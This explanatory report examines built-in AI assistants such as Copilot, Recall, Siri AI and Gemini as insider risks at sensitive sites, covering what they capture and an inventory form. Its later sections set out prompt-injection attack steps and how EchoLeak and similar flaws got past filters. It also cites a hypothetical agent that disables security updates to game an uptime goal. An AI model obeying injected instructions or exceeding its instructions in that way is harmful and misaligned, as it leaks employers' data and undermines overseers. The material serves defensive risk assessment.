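# Operating-system-level AI assistants as an insider threat in sensitive workplaces

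## What operating-system assistants are and why they are compared to insiders

An operating-system-level AI assistant ships as part of a device's operating system or standard office software and has access to the screen, files, mail or microphone that an ordinary app lacks. The main examples in late 2026 are Microsoft's Copilot on Windows, Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini on Android phones. People use them to find old messages, summarise documents, ask about what is on the screen and, increasingly, carry out tasks.

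That access is a problem at sites that guard secrets or run dangerous machinery. Employees there usually pass vetting before they receive a badge and a login, but the assistant on an employee's laptop may have arrived with a software update, and it can often open everything the employee can. Security specialists call a person with such access an insider, and some now use the word for software too.

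### How an assistant differs from a chatbot and from an agent

A chatbot in a browser works on what the user gives it, such as a typed question or an uploaded document. The browser isolates the web page from other programs on the computer, so the chatbot cannot read a spreadsheet open in another program. Many chatbots can now also reach a user's mail or cloud storage, but only after somebody sets up the connection.

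An operating-system-level assistant reduces or removes the need for users to paste in material. On October 7, 2026 Microsoft announced that Copilot would be able to read local files and recent activity on Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip that runs AI models locally. *Microsoft Copilot Gets File and App Control in Windows* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of a half-written report, which Copilot can draw on without the user pasting anything in. Copilot will also organise files, run diagnostics and write code on the machine. The user has to agree before it looks at files and activity, a condition that *Microsoft's AI Laptop Chip Is Finally Getting Something To Do* (Anderson, 2026) also stresses. Some of the processing happens on the PC and some on Microsoft's servers, and the software switches between the two dynamically, according to *Windows 11's Hybrid Intelligence features will breathe new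 life into Copilot+ PCs* (Bowden, 2026).

Much of this is not yet generally available. Microsoft gave no firm date for general release of the October features. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 new features at the company's Ignite conference in November, of which 76 were generally available, most of them for the Azure cloud service and not for office programs. Other parts are older. Microsoft began testing file search, a spoken "Hey, Copilot" wake phrase and a way to share a whole desktop with Copilot in preview versions of Windows between April and July 2025.

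Apple (2026) announced its assistant, Siri AI, in June and released it to users as a beta on September 14, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta With Personal Context* (2026). Siri AI searches messages, mail and photos, answers questions about what is on the screen, and acts across apps, for instance by drafting an email or editing and sharing a set of photos. It runs partly on the device and partly on servers that Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. Apple states that these servers do not store personal data or expose it to anyone, including Apple. At launch, Apple withheld Siri AI from iPhones and iPads in the European Union and from China altogether, so employees of the same multinational company may have different assistants on the same model of phone.

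The reason for the EU exception helps show what system-level access involves. Apple (2026) objected that regulators' reading of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, would force it to give any rival assistant "direct access to users' private data" and the power to control other installed applications. Apple has a commercial interest in making rivals' access sound alarming, and it says its own safeguards set Siri AI apart. But the powers to read private data and operate other programs separate this kind of assistant from an ordinary app, whoever supplies it.

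The counterpart on Android phones is Google's Gemini, which began replacing the older Google Assistant in 2024. A user can open it on top of another app, ask about what is on the screen, and connect it to Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. Some Android phone manufacturers add their own AI features, so a site rule written for Gemini will not cover every Android device brought in.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions on its own, such as sending mail, changing files or running programs, rather than only answering questions. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe an agent as an AI model combined with tools, data sources, memory and a way of planning. People design agents to work without continuous supervision towards goals that are not fully specified.

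The two terms overlap because "assistant" describes where the software sits and "agent" describes what it does. A program that fixes bugs on a remote server is an agent but isn't part of anyone's operating system, while an assistant that only summarises mail is not an agent. Copilot now covers the whole range. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) presents its new parts as Home, Autopilot, Workspaces and Code. *Copilot Autopilot is coming* (Quickenden, 2026) describes a progression in which Copilot works alongside the user, Cowork completes a task the user sets, and Autopilot takes a goal and keeps working on it in the cloud. Autopilot still requires early access or an extra licence. The tutorial *Enable or Disable Copilot Cowork to Automatically Take Actions in Copilot app* describes a Windows 11 setting that lets Cowork act automatically on the user's behalf. Administrators can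 turn this setting on or off for every account on a machine.

Product names are therefore a poor guide to what a site has approved. The problem grew in August 2026, when Microsoft began merging its consumer and workplace Copilot apps. Fortune (2026) reported that a colour cue would help users see whether they had signed in with a personal or a business account. "Copilot" on a list of approved software could now mean a tool that answers questions or one that works unattended, used through either a personal account or one the employer manages.

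### What security specialists mean by an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as "any person" who knows about an organisation's resources or is, or once was, authorised to use them. Those resources include its staff, buildings, information, equipment and networks. CISA's examples of insiders include contractors, vendors and repair workers. An insider threat is the potential for such a person to use that access to harm the organisation, "wittingly or unwittingly", so the definition does not require bad intent.

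Practitioners commonly classify insiders as malicious, negligent or compromised. Security Magazine describes malicious insiders as people who abuse their access on purpose, negligent ones as people who cause harm by mistake, and compromised ones as people whose credentials or devices an attacker has taken over. INSA, an association for the US intelligence and national security community, similarly traces insider harm to deliberate acts, accidents and stolen credentials.

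CISA divides insider threats differently. It separates intentional from unintentional threats, and splits the unintentional into negligence, where someone knows the rules and ignores them, and accident. It also lists collusion with an outside party and threats from third parties such as contractors. It has no category for the compromised insider, and counts an employee opening an infected attachment as an accident, even though an attacker may end up controlling the account. CISA kept the distinction between intent and error in January 2026, when it issued new material on calculated harm and unintentional mistakes, according to MeriTalk. The three-way scheme is more useful for assistants, because a takeover by an outsider is one of the main things a site has to plan for.

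Insiders are hard to catch because their harmful acts resemble their ordinary work. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Rex Booth, chief information security officer at the identity-management company SailPoint, says that when legitimate credentials are in use, it is extremely difficult to tell malice from a mistake or a hijacked account. Research cited by CISA found that insider incidents took an average of 81 days to contain.

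### Three ways an assistant resembles an insider

An honest employee who wants a summary or a translation can leak protected information to a supplier's servers through the assistant. SecureWorld recalled a recent case in which CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception from the Department of Homeland Security. That upload to a chatbot was deliberate, but with an operating-system-level assistant, the employee may only have to ask a question while the document is open. The employee is then a negligent or accidental insider, and the assistant is the channel. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reported that the agency's revised guide, released in September 2026, warns of staff exposing sensitive information through unapproved AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine described the guide's AI material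 more narrowly, as dealing with AI that people use to manipulate or deceive.

**An outsider takes control of the assistant.** The usual route is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in an email, document or web page and the assistant follows them as if its user had written them. The attacker needs no password, because the assistant is already signed in. The five governments' cyber agencies directly compare a hijacked agent to a compromised insider, because it can use its legitimate access to copy data out or disable defences while appearing to function normally. The person giving the orders may also be an employee. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an employee without administrator rights asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it.

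**The assistant exceeds its instructions by itself.** The agencies give the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to maximize a system's uptime and disables security updates because they cause restarts. This is a familiar pattern in AI research called specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of a goal in an unwelcome way. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust made a similar point to SecureWorld, saying that agents with broad and lasting permissions can expose data or act outside their intended scope without any human intent. Such cases do not fit well into the usual classes of insider, because an investigator may find no motive, careless employee or stolen password.

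An assistant that can only answer questions cannot disable software updates, but an employee can still leak information through it. The assistant only needs access to the information and a connection to an outside server.

Practitioners disagree about whether "insider" is the right word for software. CISA's definition covers people, and according to SecureWorld, the revised guide does not address AI agents as a source of insider risk. Booth and Security Magazine, however, count agents as insiders.

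### What the three kinds of site protect

Classified sites, which include military and intelligence buildings and the premises of private companies, protect information whose disclosure would damage national security. PubKGroup, which covers government contracting, says the US National Industrial Security Program safeguards classified information that governments release to contractors, licensees and grantees. The main adversary is a foreign intelligence service, which can use stolen devices, intercept signals or recruit someone with a clearance. INSA warns that adversaries of the US defence industry are turning to people with trusted access as outer defences improve. Secrecy takes priority over almost everything else because nobody can undo a disclosure. Much of the sensitive information is spoken, so a phone with a live microphone is a risk even if it never connects to the site's network.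 These sites usually also hold controlled unclassified information, which US law or policy requires people to protect.

Industrial sites such as power stations, water works and chemical plants must keep physical equipment running safely and continuously. The computers and controllers that run this equipment are called operational technology. The adversaries include states that want to be able to cause damage in a crisis, criminals who halt production and demand a ransom, and employees with a grievance. CISA counts deleting code and deliberately failing to follow maintenance procedures as sabotage. Sites also need to keep process recipes from competitors and network diagrams from intruders. The worst outcome, though, is a wrong command to a machine, so software that can act is a greater worry here than software that can only read. An assistant can matter even if it is not on the control network,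 because an engineer's office laptop may well hold the drawings, the remote-access settings and the maintenance schedule.

Research sites protect unpublished results, designs, source code, trade secrets, and often personal data about patients or volunteers. Some of this information falls under export controls, which restrict sharing certain technical information with foreign nationals even inside the country. Competitors and foreign governments are the obvious adversaries, and CISA lists scientific and engineering methods among the targets of economic espionage. Departing staff may also take information with them. CISA counts taking an organisation's ideas as theft even when the person taking them came up with them, though a scientist who has spent years on a project may disagree. Laboratories also depend on visitors, students, partners abroad, personal laptops and the habit of sharing, so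 their staff may resist rules that people in a military building accept without complaint.

Many workplaces fit more than one of these categories. A national laboratory may do classified work in one building, operate a reactor in the next, and host visiting students across the road.

Sites can consider four measures, alone or in combination. A ban keeps devices out of an area or switches off the assistant's features. An isolated network runs an AI model behind an air gap, with no connection to the internet or to less trusted networks, so data crosses only by controlled transfer. With enterprise controls, a commercial assistant stays in use, but administrators restrict what it can read, where its data goes and which actions it may take. In a data-flow audit, testers measure what the assistant sends, to whom, and how long the recipient keeps it, without relying on the supplier's documentation.

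## Listing what an assistant captures and where the data is processed

A site needs to know what each assistant records and where the records go before it can choose sensibly among bans, isolated networks, enterprise controls and audits. One assistant may collect material in several ways, each with its own storage period and readers, so the inventory has to list each feature separately.

### What each capture route stores

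**Periodic screenshots.** Some software takes screenshots at intervals so that the user can search past activity. The best-documented example is Recall, a Windows feature for Copilot+ PCs. It captures whatever is visible, including programs with no AI features of their own, such as a drawing viewer. Recall keeps the images on the PC, possibly for months, and Microsoft states that only the user can read them. If the user instead shows an assistant the current screen while asking a question, the image becomes part of the conversation, and the supplier usually keeps it as long as the conversation itself.

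**Screen text read through accessibility functions.** Operating systems have accessibility functions that pass a window's text, buttons and input fields to screen readers for blind people. An assistant with the same access gets the exact text without taking a picture, and it can often press the buttons too. The functions store nothing themselves, so retention depends on what the assistant does with the text. *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* (Schneier, 2025) notes that Signal, a messaging app, keeps its window out of Recall with a Windows feature meant for copyright protection. That feature blanks the window in screenshots but is not designed to hide text from accessibility functions, so it may not stop an assistant that uses them. A site therefore has to check the two routes separately.

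Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, searches mail, chats and documents in the employer's cloud and returns only what the user's account can already open. Many organisations have folders that far too many people can open, and a search assistant makes their contents easy to find. Microsoft also keeps the questions and answers in the user's mailbox, where the employer's retention rules apply and compliance staff can search them, so a summary of a protected document becomes another record that needs protecting.

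Ahmed (2026) suggests in *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* that Siri AI's search of an iPhone's messages and mail may be less invasive than it sounds. The main question for a sensitive workplace is whether the phone also has a work mail account, because the assistant could search that too.

**Wake-word listening.** To respond to a phrase such as "Hey, Copilot", a device has to process sound continuously. A small program on the device typically compares the last few seconds with the phrase and then overwrites them. When Microsoft began testing its wake phrase in 2025, it said the device held a ten-second audio buffer in memory and never saved it to disk. Speech after the phrase goes to Microsoft's servers. The weakness of this design is that an assistant can switch on by accident. Apple denied wrongdoing but agreed in January 2025 to pay $95 million to settle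 a lawsuit from users who alleged that Siri had recorded private conversations this way. In 2019 Apple had apologised for letting outside contractors listen to samples of Siri recordings to check their quality.

Meeting transcription software is meant to keep everything. Microsoft Teams puts recordings and transcripts in the cloud storage of the organisation that hosts the meeting, usually where participants can open them. Recordings expire after 120 days by default, though administrators can change that. If a supplier or partner university hosts the call, the transcript is stored on that organisation's systems, under its rules. One participant's assistant also captures everyone else's speech, including people who have switched off their own assistants. Some phones transcribe recordings locally, so nothing leaves the phone until the user shares the file or a backup runs.

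### What Recall records in a working day

Once a user turns Recall on, it saves a picture of the screen at intervals if the content has changed since the last one. Software on the PC extracts the text from each picture by optical character recognition. A model then converts the pictures and text into vectors, lists of numbers that place items with similar meanings close together. These vectors make up the searchable index, which lets a user find something without knowing its filename. Microsoft's example is a search for "blue sustainability slide from last meeting".

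Along with each snapshot, Recall stores the time, the window's title, how long the user spent in each app and links for reopening the item, according to Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024). TechSpot reports that the security researcher Alexander Hagenah calls the result a "comprehensive behavioral profile". At a sensitive site, window titles and times could reveal a project's name and who works on it even if no snapshot showed a protected page.

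Recall does not record sound, continuous video, private browsing in the main browsers, copyright-protected material, or apps and websites that the user or employer has blocked. Another filter, on by default, looks for passwords, national ID numbers and credit card numbers. But Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* warns that parts of a blocked website can still appear in a snapshot, for instance in the browser's history. Chipp.in reports that The Register tested the sensitive-data filter in 2025 and judged it "good, but not good enough", because it missed some sensitive data when the tester tried to trick it.

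A bigger limitation for most sites is that the default filter looks for the secrets of private individuals and cannot recognise an unpublished result or a diagram of a plant network. Employers can have Recall exclude documents with certain sensitivity labels, but this protects only labelled documents.

In 2024, Microsoft's *Manage Recall* page for administrators gave the interval between pictures as five seconds while the screen was changing. The current version gives only "periodically". At five seconds, Recall could save at most 5,760 pictures in an eight-hour day (8 × 3,600 ÷ 5). The real number is lower because Recall skips an interval when nothing on the screen has changed. An engineer who reads one page for ten minutes without scrolling adds one picture instead of 120. Breaks and blocked apps reduce the total further. If the screen changed in two fifths of the intervals, Recall would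 save about 2,300 pictures. One picture is enough to copy a page, so Recall will probably capture almost any document that stays open for more than a few seconds.

How long Recall keeps its pictures depends on a storage allowance and an age limit. Microsoft's *Manage your Recall snapshots and disk space* gives a default allowance of 25 GB on a 256 GB disk, 75 GB on a 512 GB disk and 150 GB on a disk of 1 TB or more. Users can also set an age limit of 30, 60, 90 or 180 days. If nobody sets one, Recall deletes the oldest pictures only when the allowance is full. An ordinary laptop could plausibly hold half a year of somebody's work. At the maximum rate, the roughly 128 working days in a 180-day period would produce some 737,000 pictures, which would fit into the 75 GB allowance if they averaged about 100 kilobytes each. At the more realistic rate of 2,300 a day, they could average about 250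 kilobytes and still fit.

In the version of Recall that Microsoft documented before release, paused capture resumed automatically at midnight. If an operator paused it at the start of a night shift, Recall would have started recording again before the shift ended.

The list needs a separate entry for remote access, because a site that lets staff connect from home may have pictures of its screens on computers it does not control. Recall leaves out sessions in some of Microsoft's remote-desktop programs, but it records other remote-desktop programs unless they block screen capture. Windows removes Recall by default from PCs that an employer manages, and employees cannot turn it on themselves. On their own Copilot+ PCs, employees decide whether to use it.

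### How Microsoft rebuilt Recall after 2024

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024 and planned to release it on June 18. The first design stored the extracted text in an ordinary database file. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) pointed out that malware could now target a single file full of valuable information, and cited a test by the security researcher Kevin Beaumont. Beaumont tested a PC with Recall by running a widely available infostealer, a type of malware that collects data and sends it to an attacker. Microsoft's security software detected it, but the automatic response took more than ten minutes, and by then the infostealer had taken the Recall data. Hagenah released a tool called TotalRecall that extracted the same database.

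Microsoft announced in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) that Recall would be off by default, require a sign-in check to open and have an encrypted index. On June 13 the company postponed the release and limited the preview to volunteer testers. It published a rebuilt design in September 2024 and released Recall in April 2025, after two delays, as ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reported.

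The rebuilt version works in five steps:

1. Recall saves a picture and encrypts it with a key of its own.
2. The keys stay in an enclave, a region of memory that a layer of software beneath Windows seals off. Even an administrator cannot read it. A security chip ties the keys to one user on one PC.
3. When the user opens Recall, Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system, checks the user's face or fingerprint. A PIN works as a fallback.
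4. The enclave runs the search, decrypts the results and passes them to a background service, which has the same protection against interference as antivirus software.
5. A separate program displays the results. It runs outside the enclave, and Microsoft's own design classes it as untrusted.

The permission the user gives in the third step expires after a time, and Recall limits how fast anyone can send requests. This version should stop several threats that the first did not. A thief who copies the disk gets encrypted files, and a colleague with another account on the same PC cannot open them.

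### What the 2026 bypass showed

Hagenah returned to Recall in 2026 and found no fault with the encryption. He called the enclave "rock solid", according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. His new tool, TotalRecall Reloaded, targets the display program in the fifth step. Any software running under the user's account, without administrator rights, can insert its own code into that program and request data through the same interfaces the program normally uses.

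The tool needs the user to pass the sign-in check, but it can wait for that to happen. Tech Brew's *Is it time to recall Windows 11?* (2026) explains that it can also bring up the genuine Windows prompt itself, so a user who approves an unexpected request gives the attacker access to the store. According to Windows Central, that access can last long after the user has finished with Recall. Hagenah says repeated requests get round the time limit. Without any sign-in, the tool could fetch the most recent snapshots, read some of the accompanying data and delete the whole database.

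Hagenah reported this to Microsoft on March 6, 2026, with source code. Microsoft closed the case on April 3, concluding that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* quotes David Weston, a Microsoft security vice president, who told The Verge that the access patterns "do not represent a bypass of a security boundary". According to Tech Brew, the reasoning is that Windows deliberately allows one program to interact with another, and antivirus software depends on it.

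Microsoft's reply is partly right. Its 2024 design did allow programs outside the enclave to receive data once the user had signed in, and malware on a PC can take its own screenshots whether or not Recall is running. But in the same document, Microsoft presented the time limit as a restriction on malware that tries to "ride along" with a user's sign-in, which is how Hagenah's tool works. Microsoft also stated that snapshots are available only after a Windows Hello check. That conflicts with the finding that recent snapshots can be read without one, which Weston's statement does not address.

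Describing the snapshots as "encrypted" in an inventory is therefore accurate but incomplete, because the encryption protects against a thief or a curious colleague but not against malware in the employee's own session. Such malware could take screenshots from the day it arrived even without Recall, but Recall would also let it collect the previous months' snapshots. Administrators cannot view an employee's snapshots, so after a suspected leak the site's investigators would need the employee's help to find out what the store contained, and an intruder might already have deleted the snapshots.

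Microsoft is also testing a more limited successor, an app called Context Vault that stores only what the user adds by hand and takes no automatic screenshots, according to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*.

### Where the processing happens

Recall saves and analyses snapshots on the device without needing an internet connection, and Microsoft states that it never receives them. Some data can still leave the device. Recall occasionally downloads icons for websites in the snapshots, Windows may send diagnostic data, and users can attach screenshots to complaints about Recall. In the European Economic Area, users can also export snapshots to other companies' apps and websites, either once or continuously. Managed PCs block these exports by default.

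**In the supplier's cloud.** Apple sends requests that are too hard for the device to Private Cloud Compute, and promises that these servers store no personal data. That promise relies on a 2024 design in which the phone encrypts a request so that only servers running software Apple has made public can read it, and the servers delete the data after answering. Apple says a user can see some of this traffic by turning on a log of requests that leave the device and exporting it as a file. The log helps in reviewing past requests only if someone had already turned it on.

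Google processes Gemini data in several ways. A small model, Gemini Nano, runs on some phones. In November 2025 Google introduced Private AI Compute, a sealed server system similar in aim to Apple's, for certain features on its Pixel phones. Under its 2025 privacy notice for the ordinary Gemini app, however, Google kept conversations from personal accounts for 18 months by default, and for up to 72 hours even when the user had turned history off. Human reviewers read some of them, and Google could keep reviewed conversations for up to three years. Google asked users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. Employer-managed accounts have stricter terms, so the account type can matter as much as the phone.

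These differences matter little to a classified site, because sending classified information to an unapproved server is a breach even if the server deletes it immediately. They matter more to a laboratory deciding whether partners may discuss unpublished work near their phones.

**On another company's computers, or with another company's model.** Siri AI can process requests on Google Cloud as well as on the device and Apple's own servers. Apple announced this in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, and it was the first time the company had extended Private Cloud Compute to another company's data centres. Willison quotes Apple as saying that the most demanding requests go there, "including agentic tool-use and complex reasoning". The requests in which the assistant does the most are therefore the most likely to leave Apple's data centres. Apple says that its privacy protections apply on Google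 Cloud too, and Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple adds new popup for AI features* that Apple now shows users a notice for features that send data there.

One company's model can run on another company's computers. Apple built its current models with technology from Google's Gemini, but they are not the models Google offers its own customers, according to Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, whom Bloomberg Government quoted in *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026). Requests made through Extensions, which connect Siri to outside AI services, do go to a separate company. These arrangements can also change within one product, so an administrator who records only the product's name can miss the change. When Microsoft added Anthropic's Claude models to Microsoft 365 Copilot as an option in September 2025, it sent those requests to servers outside its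 own environment and under Anthropic's terms. In January 2026 it made Anthropic a subprocessor, meaning a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf and under its contract.

Some assistants can read and operate apps whose makers never agreed to it. In December 2025 ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, and the manufacturer ZTE released a test phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built into the operating system. The user describes a task, such as comparing prices in several shopping apps, and the assistant reads the screen and taps and types as a person would. Within days, users reported that WeChat, China's main messaging app, had logged them out. ByteDance turned off the assistant's control of WeChat and then restricted its use in financial apps. The company said it did not store screen content on its servers or train its models on it, but the content still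 passes through those servers whenever a model there has to interpret the screen. A site's own app could be exposed in the same way, even if its developers never connected it to an AI service.

### An inventory form

Each sheet covers one feature on one type of device with one type of account. The example describes Recall on a laptop with a 512 GB disk, where administrators have allowed the feature and have not changed its storage settings.

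| Item | Example | Site's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Device, operating system and owner | Copilot+ laptop, Windows 11, employer | |
| Feature and account type | Recall, work account | |
| What starts the capture | Automatic after the employee opts in, when the screen changes | |
| What it captures | Pictures of the screen, no sound | |
| What it stores | Pictures, extracted text, search index, window titles, times | |
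| Where it stores this | Encrypted, on the laptop | |
| How long it keeps this | No age limit; deletes the oldest pictures when 75 GB is full | |
| Who can read it | The employee after sign-in; malware in the employee's session; not administrators | |
| Who processes it, and whose model | The laptop, with Microsoft's software | |
| Other ways data can leave | Feedback attachments, diagnostic data, icon downloads; export off | |
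| What it can do in other apps | Passes copied text or a picture to another app at the user's request | |
| Site information the filters miss | Drawings without a sensitivity label | |
| Evidence, with date | Supplier's documentation and the laptop's settings; no traffic test yet | |
| Unknowns | Current interval between snapshots | |
| Person responsible and next check | IT security officer, after the next major Windows update | |

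## Working out how an assistant can leak data or act against the site

The inventory shows what each assistant can reach, and the site then has to work out how that access could lead to harm. A measure that stops one cause of harm may do nothing about another. An email filter that blocks hostile messages, for example, won't stop an engineer from giving a drawing to a chatbot. The site therefore needs to separately assess leaks by well-meaning staff, hijacking by outsiders and assistants that exceed their instructions.

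### Honest leaks

Tom's Hardware reported that Samsung's semiconductor division recorded three leaks within 20 days of letting its engineers use ChatGPT in 2023. One employee submitted the source code of a confidential program to fix errors in it. Another entered the test patterns Samsung uses to find defective chips and asked for a better version. A third transcribed a recording of a meeting with Naver's app and gave the transcript to ChatGPT to prepare a presentation, so two outside companies received the contents of the meeting. Samsung warned its staff that it could not get the data back from external servers. Its spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny the leaks.

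All three employees were apparently trying to do their jobs faster with material they were allowed to see. Neither vetting nor monitoring for people who open files outside their role would have flagged them.

Samsung first responded by limiting each question to 1,024 bytes, roughly 170 words of English. That stops someone from submitting a whole meeting transcript at once, but a password or a short process recipe still fits. In May 2023 the company banned such tools. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) reported that Samsung later described the ban as temporary and promised to build its own tools for translation and summaries.

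The restrictions lasted about three years. In June 2026 Samsung's consumer electronics division officially introduced ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude, according to Edaily, a South Korean business newspaper. The semiconductor division was already using Claude and planned to add the other two. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* describes the rollout to all the company's employees in Korea as one of OpenAI's largest. The new tools run under business contracts, which can prevent the supplier from training its models on Samsung's data, but the data still goes to the supplier's servers.

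Data can leak through an AI tool even at an organisation that already blocks it. Politico reported on January 27, 2026 that CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded contracting documents to ChatGPT the previous summer. None of the documents was classified, but they were marked "for official use only", according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. Four officials told Politico that the uploads set off security alerts and led to a review by the Department of Homeland Security.

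CISA disputed the officials' timeline. It said in a statement, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*, that Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception given to some employees. The agency blocks ChatGPT by default. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to the acting director to ask what the "short-term and limited" permission covered, what guidance came with it, and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the documents. He also requested a copy of every document (Grassley, 2026).

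If the officials' account is right, the alerts worked, but only after the documents had left. The weak point was the exception, and a site that grants one should specify which kinds of information it covers, as well as who may use which tool.

When staff can ask an operating-system-level assistant about whatever is open, rare mistakes add up quickly. If 500 employees each ask ten questions a day, or 5,000 in total, and one question in 10,000 involves a protected document, the site has a leak every two working days on average. The one-in-10,000 rate is an assumption, which a site can replace with its own estimate by checking a sample of real questions.

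### How an outsider takes over an assistant

Prompt injection works because a language model receives a single sequence of text containing the supplier's standing instructions, the employee's question and any emails or documents the software has fetched. Developers mark the outside material and train the model not to follow instructions in it, but this training only makes the model less likely to follow them. A language model cannot enforce the strict separation between commands and data that ordinary software can.

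The attack would matter much less if the assistant had no access of its own. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its access. The computer scientist Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder that also held the computer's billing records. A user with no access to those records told the compiler to save its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

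An attack on an office assistant that can search mail usually goes like this:

1. An outsider with no account at the site sends an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant.
2. The email sits in the mailbox. Later the employee asks the assistant an ordinary question, and the assistant's search retrieves the email along with other material.
3. The model processes the question, the employee's files and the email together, and treats the instructions in the email as part of its task.
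4. The assistant collects protected information. The file system allows this because the request comes from the employee's own session.
5. The information leaves through something the assistant or its app normally does, such as loading a picture from the web.

The fourth step explains why ordinary access controls do not help. The employee is allowed to open the file, and the controls check that permission but not who wrote the instruction.

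### EchoLeak and later flaws

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security found in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the attack got past three safeguards. The first was a filter that looked for instructions aimed at Copilot, so the researchers worded their email as a request to its human reader. The second removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed links in a less common format. The third let the app load pictures only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch material from anywhere on request, so the app could send out stolen information as part of a picture's address.

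The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, without clicking anything. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken picture. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and it became public in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

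Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from an AI system in commercial use. It has no known victims, so "a successful demonstration against a live product" is more accurate. The lack of known victims is only modestly reassuring, because the attack was designed so that the employee would not notice it.

The newest comparable case is ReLeak, a set of three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Cato's AI research team disclosed on December 3, 2026. Each again begins with an email that the employee need not open. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the information could leave through an image's web address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft stated in its documentation that the sandbox for running code blocked outgoing traffic,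 but the block failed. Microsoft fixed the three flaws on September 17, November 11 and November 15, and Cato knows of no real-world attacks using them.

The same team had exposed a similar flaw the year before. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made." The two cases support that view, because Microsoft closed the routes EchoLeak used to send data out and the researchers then found others.

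*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could expose sign-in codes, emails and meeting details after an employee clicked a single link. Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, rated it critical, but Microsoft rated it medium (6.5 out of 10) because it required a click (Expert Insights, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*, 2026). The damage at a particular site depends on what the affected employee's account can open, which neither rating reflects.

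Varonis also found a one-click flaw in the consumer version of Copilot. According to UNU, the United Nations University, an attacker could use it to copy data from connected accounts such as Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. Researchers worked out part of the method by repeatedly asking Copilot why it had blocked an action. Suppliers have patched this flaw too, but it matters to employers whose staff use personal Copilot accounts on work computers, because the employer's settings may not apply to those accounts.

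On phones, the danger goes beyond stored data. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how the security company's researchers took control of Google's Gemini voice assistant through notifications from WhatsApp, Slack and ordinary text messages. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* reported that the hijacked assistant could operate smart-home devices and start Zoom video calls. SafeBreach reported the flaw to Google in August 2025, and Google fixed it in mid-November. A phone that starts a video call in a room where people discuss secrets could transmit speech that nobody typed or saved.

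### What a low success rate means

Published success rates for indirect prompt injection vary widely with the model and the task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

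Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report published with the model in February 2026, shows that the success rate of attacks depends heavily on the task. When the model operated a computer through its screen and used extended reasoning, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of the test scenarios, or 57.1% with the safeguards on. In Anthropic's coding tests, no attack succeeded. An assistant that reads the screen and clicks through other programs resembles the computer-use tests much more than the coding tests. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.6, so a site should look up the current figures for its own model and type of task.

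Even a rate that sounds low can be a serious problem, because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 200 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is about 63%. An attacker can easily make 200 attempts by emailing 200 employees once each. One success is enough if that employee's assistant retrieves the email and can open something valuable.

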